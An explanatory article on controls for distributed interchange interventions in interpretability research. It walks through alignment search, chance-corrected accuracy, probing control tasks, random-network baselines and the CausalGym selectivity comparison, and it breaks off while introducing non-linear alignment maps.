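# Untrained-network and shuffled-variable controls for distributed interchange interventions

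## What does a distributed interchange intervention measure?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behaviour. Researchers can inspect every number in that computation, but a list of millions of weights and activations (the values that the network's units take on a given input) does not explain the behaviour to a human reader. They therefore look for a short algorithm, stated in concepts that people understand, that the network's arithmetic carries out. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) compares this work to cognitive science, which describes a mind at a level between its biochemistry and its observable behaviour, the level that David Marr called algorithmic. The paper also warns against "just-so" stories, explanations that sound right but have no connection with the model's internal workings.

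A distributed interchange intervention tests whether a network computes its output the way a proposed algorithm does. The researcher takes the network's hidden state (its vector of activations at one layer) on two different inputs, transforms both vectors, swaps part of one for the same part of the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. But the researcher has to train the transformation, and a flexible enough transformation passes the test even on a network with random weights. The test therefore needs controls. Repeating the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network, or for a variable whose values the researcher has shuffled, shows how much of the score the method can produce on its own.

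### What it means to implement an algorithm

Two programs can agree on every input and still work differently. The standard example in this literature is the hierarchical equality task, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, took over from psychology, where it serves as a test of relational reasoning. The input is four objects, and the answer is the truth value of

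$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4).$$

The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True when both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, and (A, B, C, C) is False. One algorithm works out whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. Another stores only whether the left pair is equal and does everything else in a single final step. A third stores only the identity of the first object. All three give the right answer on every input, so checking a trained network's answers cannot show which of them it implements.

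Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a complicated one, separates them by intervention. It treats the algorithm as a graph of variables, each computed from the ones before it. An intermediate quantity such as "the first two inputs are equal" is a high-level variable. To intervene is to set a variable to a value of one's choosing and let the rest of the computation run. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the network, $\mathcal{H}$ for the algorithm and $\tau$ for a translation from network states to values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm abstracts the network when

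$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention that fixes the units $I$ at the values $i$. In words: intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Nobody can check every intervention on a real network. In practice researchers restrict themselves to values that some actual input produces, which is where the interchange comes in. They run the network on a base, the input whose computation they will alter, and on a source, the input from which they take the new value.

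Take (A, A, B, B) as the base and (C, D, E, F) as the source, and let the variable be the left equality.

| Input | Left pair equal | Right pair equal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, B) | yes | yes | True |
| Source (C, D, E, F) | no | no | True |
| Base with the source's left value | no | yes | False |

The algorithm outputs True on each input alone but False after the swap. This makes the pair informative, because the output would be True if the swap did nothing or if it copied over the source's entire state.

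To make the same swap in a network with three layers of 16 neurons, as in one version that Geiger and colleagues trained, the researcher records the first layer's 16 activations for the base and for the source. A transformation turns each set of activations into 16 new coordinates, and a block of, say, eight stands for the left equality. The researcher overwrites the base's block with the source's, undoes the transformation, and runs layers two and three. If the network now outputs False, it has behaved as the algorithm does under the same swap. One match proves little, so the evidence is the proportion of matches over thousands of pairs.

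### Why the swap needs a map

Swapping raw neurons, as early work did, is simpler but fails when a network spreads one variable over several neurons. The same paper gives a toy example in which a two-neuron network computes "P and Q". The network takes False as 0 and True as 1, rotates the input by 20 degrees, and answers True when the two activations sum to more than 1.8. The hypothesised algorithm keeps P in one variable and Q in another. The activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base (False, True) and (0.60, 1.28) for the source (True, True). With P taken from the source, the algorithm outputs True. Copying the first neuron's activation from the source into the base gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network answers False.

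Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees before the swap changes the result. The coordinates become (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source, and each coordinate holds one input. Copying the first coordinate from the source to the base and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the network outputs True. The network implements the algorithm, but along directions that don't line up with its neurons. The function that re-expresses the hidden state in these new coordinates is called the alignment map. It must be invertible so that the researcher can return to the network's coordinates after the swap.

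### Distributed alignment search

The correct rotation was obvious from the weights in the toy example, but in a real network it has to be found. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds it by training. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, class DAS as a "what-then-where" method, which starts from a candidate algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network.

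1. The researcher chooses a layer, and in a language model also a token position (a token is a word or a piece of one), and fixes the size of the block that will stand for the variable.
2. She freezes the network's weights, so that training can change only the map.
3. She draws pairs of base and source inputs and runs the algorithm, with the swap, on each pair. The algorithm's output becomes the label.
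4. The network processes both inputs up to the chosen layer. The map transforms both hidden states, the source's block replaces the base's, the inverse map returns the result to the network's coordinates, and the remaining layers compute an output.
5. A cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the label a low probability, measures the mismatch. Gradient descent adjusts the map to reduce it.
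6. When training ends, she runs the same swaps on pairs that played no part in it and counts the matches.

Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the hidden states of base and source, $\phi$ the alignment map, and $P$ the projection that keeps the coordinates in the block and sets the others to zero. The altered hidden state is

$$h^{*} = \phi^{-1}\big(P\,\phi(h_s) + (I - P)\,\phi(h_b)\big).$$

If $y_n$ is the algorithm's output for the $n$-th pair under the swap, the loss is $-\sum_n \log p(y_n \mid h^{*}_n)$. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of the $N$ held-out swaps after which the two outputs agree:

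$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{y}\, p(y \mid h^{*}_n) = y_n\Big].$$

An algorithm with two variables gets two blocks, and a single test can set their values from two different sources. Block size matters, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over it. Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretability at Scale*, learns the size along with the rotation by gradient descent.

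On hierarchical equality, DAS clearly separated two of the three algorithms. In the 16-neuron network, at the first layer and with the largest block they tried, Geiger and colleagues found an IIA of 1.00 for the algorithm with both equalities and 0.52 for the one that stores the first object's identity. The left-equality algorithm reached 0.90. A network that computes both equalities also computes the left one, so both descriptions can be true of it. A search over groups of raw neurons reached at most 0.60 for both equalities. These figures are the best of three runs and come from the training pairs, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works. Later work tends to report results on held-out pairs.

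The loss depends only on the network's final output, and nothing in the procedure examines the block itself, so the map can use any direction that produces the right output. This leaves room for disagreement over what high IIA means. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* takes it to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, hold that agreement under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account, even when the map is a rotation, as in the pronoun study. They add that more flexible maps carry additional risks.

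### Four families of alignment map

The least flexible choice is the identity map, which leaves the hidden state as it is, so the search is only over which neurons belong in the block. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that many cases of ordinary patching of individual neurons are DAS with the identity map. A good score with this map supports the strong claim that single neurons or groups of them carry the variable.

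The original version of DAS uses rotations. A rotation turns the axes and keeps all lengths and angles, so it can pick out any set of perpendicular directions but cannot stretch or skew the space. Using rotations relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that networks store each concept along directions in activation space.

An invertible linear map may also stretch and skew. For a hidden state of 16 numbers a rotation has 120 free parameters and an invertible linear map 256, but the more important difference is geometric. Let the map be a matrix $W$ and the block a single coordinate. The swap then reduces to

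$$h^{*} = h_b + \big(w \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,c,$$

where $w$ is the row of $W$ that reads the coordinate and $c$ is the matching column of $W^{-1}$. The swap measures how far base and source differ along $w$ and moves the base's hidden state by that amount along $c$. With a rotation $w$ and $c$ are the same direction. With a general linear map they can point almost anywhere relative to one another, so long as their product is 1. The map can thus read from one place and write to another.

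Invertible non-linear maps are the most flexible. The usual one is the reversible residual network, or RevNet. It splits the hidden state into two halves and adds to one half the output of a small neural network that reads the other half, then does the same in the opposite direction. Because each half stays available while the other changes, subtracting the same quantities in reverse order undoes the layer exactly. Stacking more layers and widening the small networks makes the map more powerful. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used ten layers of width 16 on hierarchical equality, and between one and eight layers of width 64 on language models. (Their "linear maps" are rotations and reflections, a narrower class than the invertible linear maps above.)

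The argument for non-linear maps is that some networks appear to store information non-linearly. There is evidence that language models arrange numbers on a helix and the days of the week on a circle. Researchers dispute how far this counts against linear maps, because a circle lies within a plane, and a rotation can isolate a plane. But a researcher who allows only rotations will miss any variable whose representation is truly curved.

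### A language task: indirect object identification

Hierarchical equality is a toy problem for small networks. The usual test on language models is indirect object identification (IOI). A prompt introduces two people, then one of them gives or says something to the other, and the model has to continue with the recipient's name. One prompt in the dataset that Sutter, Minder and colleagues used is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". They ran the IOI task on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training.

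Their candidate algorithm has one variable with two values, ABAB and ABBA. In an ABAB sentence, the names come in the order A, B, A, so the first person is the giver and the algorithm outputs the second name, B. In an ABBA sentence, the order is A, B, B, and the algorithm outputs the first name, A. The mango sentence is ABBA, with Juana as A. Swapping in the value from an ABAB source makes the algorithm output "Kristi", which would mean Kristi gives the mango to herself. No competent speaker would continue the sentence this way, so if a model's output changes from "Juana" to "Kristi" after the swap, the change comes from the swapped value and not from anything in the sentence.

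### Chance level, and a correction for it

An IIA of 0.52 is close to what a swap with no effect can score, so it does not indicate partial success. In many pairs, the base and source have the same value of the variable, so the swap should leave the answer unchanged. For example, the left pair matches in both the hierarchical base (A, A, B, B) and the source (C, C, D, E), so the correct output after the swap is the one the network gave before it. If half of the pairs are like this, a network that solves the task scores 0.50 even when the swap has no effect. A network that always answers True also scores about 0.50 when the labels are balanced.

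The remedy is to rescale. Let $b$ be the baseline, the share of test pairs on which the network's output without any swap already equals the algorithm's output with it. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\mathrm{IIA} - b}{1 - b}.$$

The corrected score is 0 if the swap has no effect, 1 if agreement is perfect, and negative if the swap lowers agreement. With a block of one coordinate, Geiger and colleagues found an IIA of 0.85 for the left equality at the first layer and 0.54 at the second. If half of their pairs share the variable's value, so that the baseline $b$ is 0.50, the corrected scores are 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 and 0.04 / 0.50 = 0.08. The baseline depends on the sample. If the left pair matched in 80 per cent of inputs, base and source would agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of random pairs, and the corrected score for an IIA of 0.85 would be 0.17 / 0.32 = 0.53. Raw IIAs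 from different papers are therefore hard to compare without their baselines.

The baseline $b$ measures how often the unswapped output matches the answer that the swap should produce. It is easy to confuse with task accuracy, which measures how often the same output matches the ordinary answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues report task accuracy next to IIA, and it was above 0.99 for their equality networks.

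IIA can also be compared with the score of a random rotation or a majority-label dummy. Wu, Geiger and colleagues had the language model Alpaca answer yes or no to whether a number lay between two boundaries. They found an IIA of 0.83 with the trained rotation and 0.53 with a random one at the same place in the network. For two control algorithms, a random rotation gave about 0.60 because the labels were unbalanced. Elsewhere in the same work, a dummy that always gave the most frequent label scored 66 per cent.

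What counts as a match also varies. The IOI experiments on Pythia choose the most probable answer from the task's own set of names, whereas *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), on language models that pick the largest of several numbers, takes the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, which is a stricter demand. But it looks only at the first token, the leading digit, so an answer that mixes the digits of two numbers can pass. The same work also reports a score that has the form of the corrected IIA and uses logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities:

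$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

Each term is the difference between the logits of two candidate answers in a single run, either with the swap, on the altered input or on the original input. Such a score detects a swap that moves the model towards an answer even if the model doesn't output that answer, in which case IIA would be zero.

None of these corrections accounts for how much of the score comes from training the map. The baseline $b$ is the network's score without any intervention, but DAS trains the map for thousands of gradient steps to find an intervention that works. The contribution of this training can be measured by training the same map, with the same data and training budget, on an untrained network or a shuffled variable, where there is no learned representation of the variable to find.

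## What did the first controls show, from probing to linear alignment maps?

Researchers met this problem before distributed interchange interventions existed, in a simpler method called probing. A researcher freezes a network's weights, collects its hidden states on many inputs and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from those states. If the probe can tell from a word's vector whether the word is a noun or a verb, the vector carries information about parts of speech. By 2018 researchers had reported accurate probes for many linguistic properties and had taken them as evidence of what networks learn about language. But the probe is also trained, so its accuracy may come from what the probe learned rather than what the network learned.

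### Probes on untrained encoders

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, compared trained encoders with untrained ones whose weights were random. The encoders were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence in both directions and turn each word into a vector that also depends on its neighbours. According to Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probes on the random encoders tagged parts of speech almost as accurately as probes on the trained ones.

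Probes can do well on a random network because it scrambles each word's vector in a fixed way, so the word is still recognisable. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that recognises the word and has memorised its usual tag will mostly be right. Zhang and Bowman found two results that support this explanation. Probes recovered the identity of nearby words most easily from the random encoders. When they cut the probe's training set, the trained encoders clearly outperformed the random ones, as expected if the probe had been memorising words and the smaller set contained too few of them.

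Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison on ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes word vectors with two BiLSTM layers. Their baseline was an untrained BiLSTM run on ELMo's trained context-free word embeddings, so the comparison isolates what ELMo learned about context. A linear probe tagged 96.3 per cent of words correctly on the untrained BiLSTM, 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 per cent on its second. By accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer was only 0.3 points better than the untrained BiLSTM.

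### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang addressed this by keeping the hidden states and changing the labels. In their control task for part-of-speech tagging, each word type (a distinct word, however often it occurs) gets one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. For example, "dog" might be an adverb and "quickly" a plural noun. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so that guessing a common tag is correct about as often as before.

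The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can beat chance only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Each word keeps the same tag across sentences, so memorised tags also help on held-out text. If the researcher drew a new tag for every occurrence, no probe could beat chance on held-out words, and the control would give no information about the probe. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

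Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) on ELMo's first layer. The MLPs were small neural networks with one or two hidden layers, each with 1,000 units by default.

| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
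|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the MLP raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. Most of the MLP's extra capacity went into memorising, so its accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a good deal.

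The gap was narrower on a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. The control randomly gives each word type one of three rules, which attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0 on real syntax and 82.4 on the control. The one-layer MLP scored 92.3 and 93.0, a selectivity of −0.7, so it learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than the grammar. But the MLPs were also the most accurate probes on this task, even after Hewitt and Liang had restricted them to raise selectivity, which they took as a sign that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of the syntactic information in ELMo.

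Dropout, which sets random units to zero during training and was then the usual way to regularize a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity. It lowered the two-layer MLP's selectivity on parts of speech from 4.2 to 3.4. Smaller hidden layers and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) worked better, but only at particular settings.

MLP probes also tended to tag the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one, a mistake linear probes made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP detects the plural ending and the proper name separately and combines them itself. If they are right, the MLP's distinction between singular and plural proper nouns comes from the probe and isn't evidence about ELMo.

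Selectivity also distinguished the trained encoder from the untrained one, which accuracy had not done. With the linear probe, selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained BiLSTM, 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second. Words are harder to recognise from the second layer, but part-of-speech accuracy is just as good there, so the probe must be relying on something other than word identity.

The same figures show that high selectivity alone is weak evidence that a representation encodes a property. A linear probe on a BiLSTM with random weights has a selectivity of 20.6, more than any MLP in the table has on the trained ELMo, though some of that comes from the trained embeddings underneath. A selectivity of 20 or 30 therefore can't be interpreted without the same probe's score on an untrained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety,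 follows the common reading and treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Hewitt and Liang, however, offered control tasks as a complement to random baselines rather than a replacement.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the property $T$:

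$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty left once $R$ is known. A probe's average cross-entropy loss on new data can't fall below $H(T \mid R)$, so $H(T)$ minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, a researcher should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a weaker probe only misses information that is there.

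The argument also applies to control tasks. A control label is a function of the word, so any representation from which the word can be recovered holds all the information about the word's random label. Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe can learn a control task is therefore not strictly true, because the representation contributes too.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe is a prompt to the language model itself instead of a separate classifier. It scored 74.48 per cent on randomly assigned tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap gave it the lowest selectivity of any probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite ranking. *Probing via Prompting* traces the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot encode a random labelling. Hewitt and Liang's own figures also count against this assumption. Subtracting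 selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe's score on the control task, which is 75.7 on the untrained BiLSTM, 71.2 on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 on the second. The type of probe and its settings are the same each time, so the differences must come from the representations.

One reply is that few researchers were asking about mutual information, which measures how much information an encoding contains about a property. A network that scrambles a sentence losslessly preserves all its information even if untrained, so a random encoder can equal a trained one on every property, and the measure cannot show what training achieved. Hewitt and Liang accept that a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from a lossless encoding, given enough data. They ask how easily a probe extracts the real property compared with an arbitrary function of the word. Zhang and Bowman's result with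 small training sets also concerns ease of extraction, since the trained encoders' advantage appeared when examples were scarce.

This reply seems right, but it limits what we can conclude from a probe. Selectivity is a property of a probe and a representation together, so "ELMo encodes parts of speech" has to become "a linear probe with this much data extracts parts of speech from ELMo far more easily than random tags". Alignment maps involve the same choice. Applied to them, Pimentel and colleagues' advice would favour the most flexible map, and later results with non-linear maps show the consequences.

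A control also rules out only the shortcut it is designed to test. Hewitt and Liang suspected that probes could rely on word identity, so they randomised labels by word. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, which only a probe that detects position can learn. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position helps to predict them. Scores are AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes had positive selectivity, averaging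 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting something besides position.

### The random-network test in the original DAS paper

Even a selective probe shows only that the hidden state contains information, which the network may never use. An interchange intervention tests for use by changing the state and measuring the effect on the output. But distributed alignment search, unlike a probe, trains its map on that output, so it may find a direction that produces the predicted output even though the network does not represent the variable being tested.

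Geiger and colleagues tested for this risk when they introduced DAS. They froze networks with random weights, which answered the hierarchical equality task at the chance rate of 50 per cent, and ran DAS on them as they had on trained networks. The input was four objects, each a vector of 4 numbers, for 16 in all. They varied the size of the hidden layer, hypothesizing that a wider layer contains more random structure for the search to exploit.

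In small networks, training the rotation did not raise the IIA. The IIA rose as the hidden layer grew to orders of magnitude more than 16 units. Geiger and colleagues explain that an oversized layer lets DAS search a large space of random mechanisms and find one that happens to change the output as required. They conclude that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure.

That conclusion is too favorable to the method. Even if DAS didn't build the mechanism in the wide networks, it found one that produced some of the right counterfactual answers in a network that had never learned to compare two objects. A researcher who sees only the IIA can't tell such a mechanism from a learned one. The test does support the equality result, because the trained networks had 16 or 32 units per layer, well below the sizes at which random networks began to pass. The search space grows fast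 with width, from 120 free parameters in a rotation of 16 units to 499,500 in a rotation of 1,000.

The same paper's language experiment had no such test, although it used a much wider layer. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 768 units per layer, to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction. At layer 9, with the largest block, the IIA was 1.00 for the candidate algorithm that stores both the negation and the relation between the two words, 1.00 for the one that stores only the word relation, and 0.96 for the one that stores only the identity of a word.

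To find out what the block held, they froze the rotation and trained another inside the block to look for the identity of a single input. In the equality networks this inner search scored about 0.51, which is chance, so the block held the relation between the objects, not the objects themselves. In BERT it scored 0.97 to 0.98, so they interpreted the apparent representation of "taxi entails car" as a pair of stored words. A perfect IIA for a relation therefore didn't mean that the network had computed the relation at that point. The inner search is a useful check, but it relies on the same kind of trained rotation, so the same doubts apply to it in wide layers.

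### Random weights in a seven-billion-parameter model

*Interpretability at Scale* studied the question in Alpaca, a version of the language model LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions. Its hidden states have 4,096 numbers per token, so the rotation matrix alone has 16.8 million entries. The task was to decide whether a number lies between two bounds. The best IIA was 0.90 for an algorithm that checks the lower bound and 0.86 for one that checks both. Two other algorithms, based on the midpoint of the range and on the range as a whole, reached only 0.70 and 0.72. These two would also solve the task perfectly, so they serve as a control for the search, showing that a trained rotation of 4,096 dimensions did not make every plausible algorithm fit.

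After reviewers asked whether IIA was well calibrated, Wu, Geiger and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a LLaMA-7B with random weights, which scored near 0 per cent on the task. At the first layer, IIA ranged from 0 to 69 per cent depending on the token, while a dummy that always predicts the majority label scored 66 per cent. They infer that the search had found a direction that pushes the random model towards "yes" or "no" but does not distinguish between the two. The search could also find a direction that pushes the model towards "dog" or "give", which are unrelated to the question.

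The correction for chance described earlier would mislead here. A random model almost never answers "yes" or "no" unprompted, so its baseline $b$ is close to zero, and an IIA of 0.69 would still be about 0.69 after correction. The dummy is a fairer comparison, and it leaves a margin of 3 points. The result is reassuring by that comparison, but it covers only one layer, and the strongest intermediate site in Alpaca was at layer 10. A baseline that matched the claim would have used the same layer and token as that site.

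Wu, Geiger and colleagues put more weight on whether an alignment carries over to new inputs. They fitted one on Alpaca with the bounds $5.49 and $8.49, where its IIA was 0.94, and tested it with $2.51 and $5.51, where its IIA was 0.95. The IIA was 0.83 when they added irrelevant sentences before the question or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". The IIA of the alignment from the random model fell to 0 on all these tests. This is good evidence that the random model's alignment depended on an accident of the particular prompts, and it is easy to collect.

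The random alignment also fell to 0 per cent on a second LLaMA with different random weights. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks trained from different starting weights would not normally share a coordinate system, so even a correct alignment would probably fail to transfer between them.

### CausalGym and the arbitrary-output control

These controls were single checks alongside a main result. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) made the control part of a benchmark and applied it to every method it compared. The benchmark has 29 tasks, 28 of them adapted from SyntaxGym, a collection of tests that psycholinguists use to compare language models with human readers. Each task pairs two grammatical sentence openings that differ in one feature, which determines the next word. For example, "The author near the senators" is followed by "is", and "The authors near the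 senators" is followed by "are".

Four tasks concern agreement of this kind. Seven concern licensing, for example whether a sentence that starts with "No consultant…" or "The consultant…" can later contain "any". Six use garden-path sentences, where a missing comma or an ambiguous verb misleads the reader about the structure, and four test whether the model keeps track of being inside a subordinate clause. The remaining eight involve long-distance dependencies, such as the gap that "who" leaves later in a sentence. Arora and colleagues ran the tasks on nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose with model size, from 62 to 89 per cent.

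Each method in the comparison supplies one direction $a$ in the hidden state, and the intervention replaces the base's value along $a$ with the source's. In the notation of the previous section, the reading direction $w$ and the writing direction $c$ are the same vector, so this is about as constrained as a distributed interchange intervention can be. DAS trains $a$ on the model's output. Two other choices of $a$ are the weights of a linear probe and the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. The remaining methods are linear discriminant analysis, principal component analysis, clustering and a random vector.

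The score compares the odds of the two possible next words before and after the swap. With $y_b$ the correct next word for the base and $y_s$ the one for the source, $p$ the model's probabilities and $p^{*}$ its probabilities after the swap, the log odds-ratio is

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p^{*}(y_s \mid b, s)}{p^{*}(y_b \mid b, s)}\right).$$

If the model favours "is" over "are" by 10 to 1 before the swap and "are" over "is" by 5 to 1 after it, the ratio is 50 and the score is about 3.9. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect. Unlike IIA, the score has no upper limit, so it can still distinguish between methods that all flip the answer. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the score at the best-scoring position in the sentence, and they averaged these scores over layers. Each method had 400 training examples, and DAS took only 100 gradient steps.

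For the control, Arora and colleagues replaced the two answers with " dog" and " give", as in the Alpaca check. On the gender task, "he" becomes "dog" and "she" becomes "give". DAS then trains a new direction to make the model switch between "dog" and "give" according to the name's gender, a link that the model has no reason to contain. Selectivity is the log odds-ratio on the real task minus that on the control. Arora and colleagues say that they could not copy Hewitt and Liang's control exactly because the labels in their own tasks already depend on the word. Their control keeps the real input feature, unshuffled, and makes only its connection to the output arbitrary.

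Ranked by raw odds, DAS won easily. Selectivity reordered the methods, as the averages over all 29 tasks show.

| Pythia model | DAS, odds | Probe, odds | Difference of means, odds | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity | Difference of means, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
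| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 1.4B | 9.58 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS's odds score was two to four times the probe's at every model size. The two were equally selective at 70 million parameters, but the probe was more selective from 160 million upwards. From 1.4 billion, even the difference of means, which requires no training, was more selective than DAS. The share of DAS's score that remained after the subtraction fell from 47 per cent in the smallest model to 25 per cent in the largest. That fits what Geiger and colleagues saw in random networks, where a wider hidden layer gave the search more dimensions to use. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

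The effect is clearer on single tasks. In the 1-billion-parameter model, one task is to choose whether "ever" or "never" should follow a sentence that opens with "No consultant" or "The consultant". DAS scored 14.09 on it and the probe 7.14. Subtracting the control left DAS with 2.02 and the probe with 7.12. The 14-million-parameter model is right on this task only 38 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, yet DAS still scored 5.50. Replacing the model's entire hidden state at a position with the source's scored 0.10. One trained direction moved the output far more than the source's entire state did, so most of its effect can't come from information that the model was using.

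The probe's lead over DAS is less certain than DAS's loss. Arora and colleagues trained two probes with different regularisation for each of the larger models and reported the better one. At 160 million parameters, the other probe had a selectivity of 2.75, below DAS's 2.93, so whether the probe beats DAS at that size depends on how the probe is tuned.

The words "dog" and "give" are also not equally arbitrary in every sentence. On the task built from sentences like "What the young man did was…", where the model should continue with a verb such as "make", the probe's selectivity in the 1-billion model (11.38) is twice its odds score (5.59), so its control score must have been strongly negative. This is probably because "give" is itself a verb that fits after "did was", so the swap raised "give" when the control called for "dog". Replacing the whole hidden state produces the same jump, which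 rules out an artefact of the probe's training. Without this task and its longer variant, the probe's average selectivity falls to about 3.9 and that of DAS stays at about 3.3, so the probe still scores higher. But a control with a fixed pair of output words can inflate a method's selectivity on some tasks, and averaging over both assignments of the two words would remove most of the distortion.

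Arora and colleagues also applied DAS to checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia from across training, on two of the tasks. For the choice between "any" and "some", an effect appeared at the main verb by step 1,000. The auxiliary verb became important at step 2,000 and the word "that" at step 3,000. They take this as evidence that the model learns the mechanism in discrete stages. However, DAS found an effect at every checkpoint, including the one at initialisation, so the evidence for stages has to come from where in the sentence the effect is strongest, rather than from whether there is one. DAS and the probe largely agreed on that position.

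*CausalGym* was restricted to a single direction per variable, and left maps with several dimensions and non-linear maps for others to benchmark.

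## How well can an algorithm be aligned to an untrained network?

The controls described so far used alignment maps no more flexible than a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter and colleagues, removes that limit by repeating the original DAS experiments with RevNets, which are invertible non-linear maps, on both trained networks and networks with random weights. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the task. But gradient descent may not find this map, so how often it succeeds has to be tested experimentally.

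### Three algorithms for one trained network

The first experiment again uses the hierarchical equality task, with a network of three 16-unit layers. It tests the same three algorithms as the original DAS paper. One stores both equalities, another stores only the left equality, and the third stores the identity of the first object.

Sutter and colleagues trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 others. For the algorithm with both equalities, a third of the swaps replaced the left equality, a third replaced the right, and a third replaced both. Each equality held in half of the inputs, so the baseline $b$ is about 0.50.

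The maps fitted at each layer were the identity map, a linear map and a RevNet, with blocks of one, two or eight coordinates per variable. For the identity map, the search built each block by repeatedly adding the neuron that lowered the loss most. If each small network inside the ten-layer RevNet has one hidden layer, the RevNet has roughly 5,000 weights, compared with about 800 in the network it is supposed to explain.

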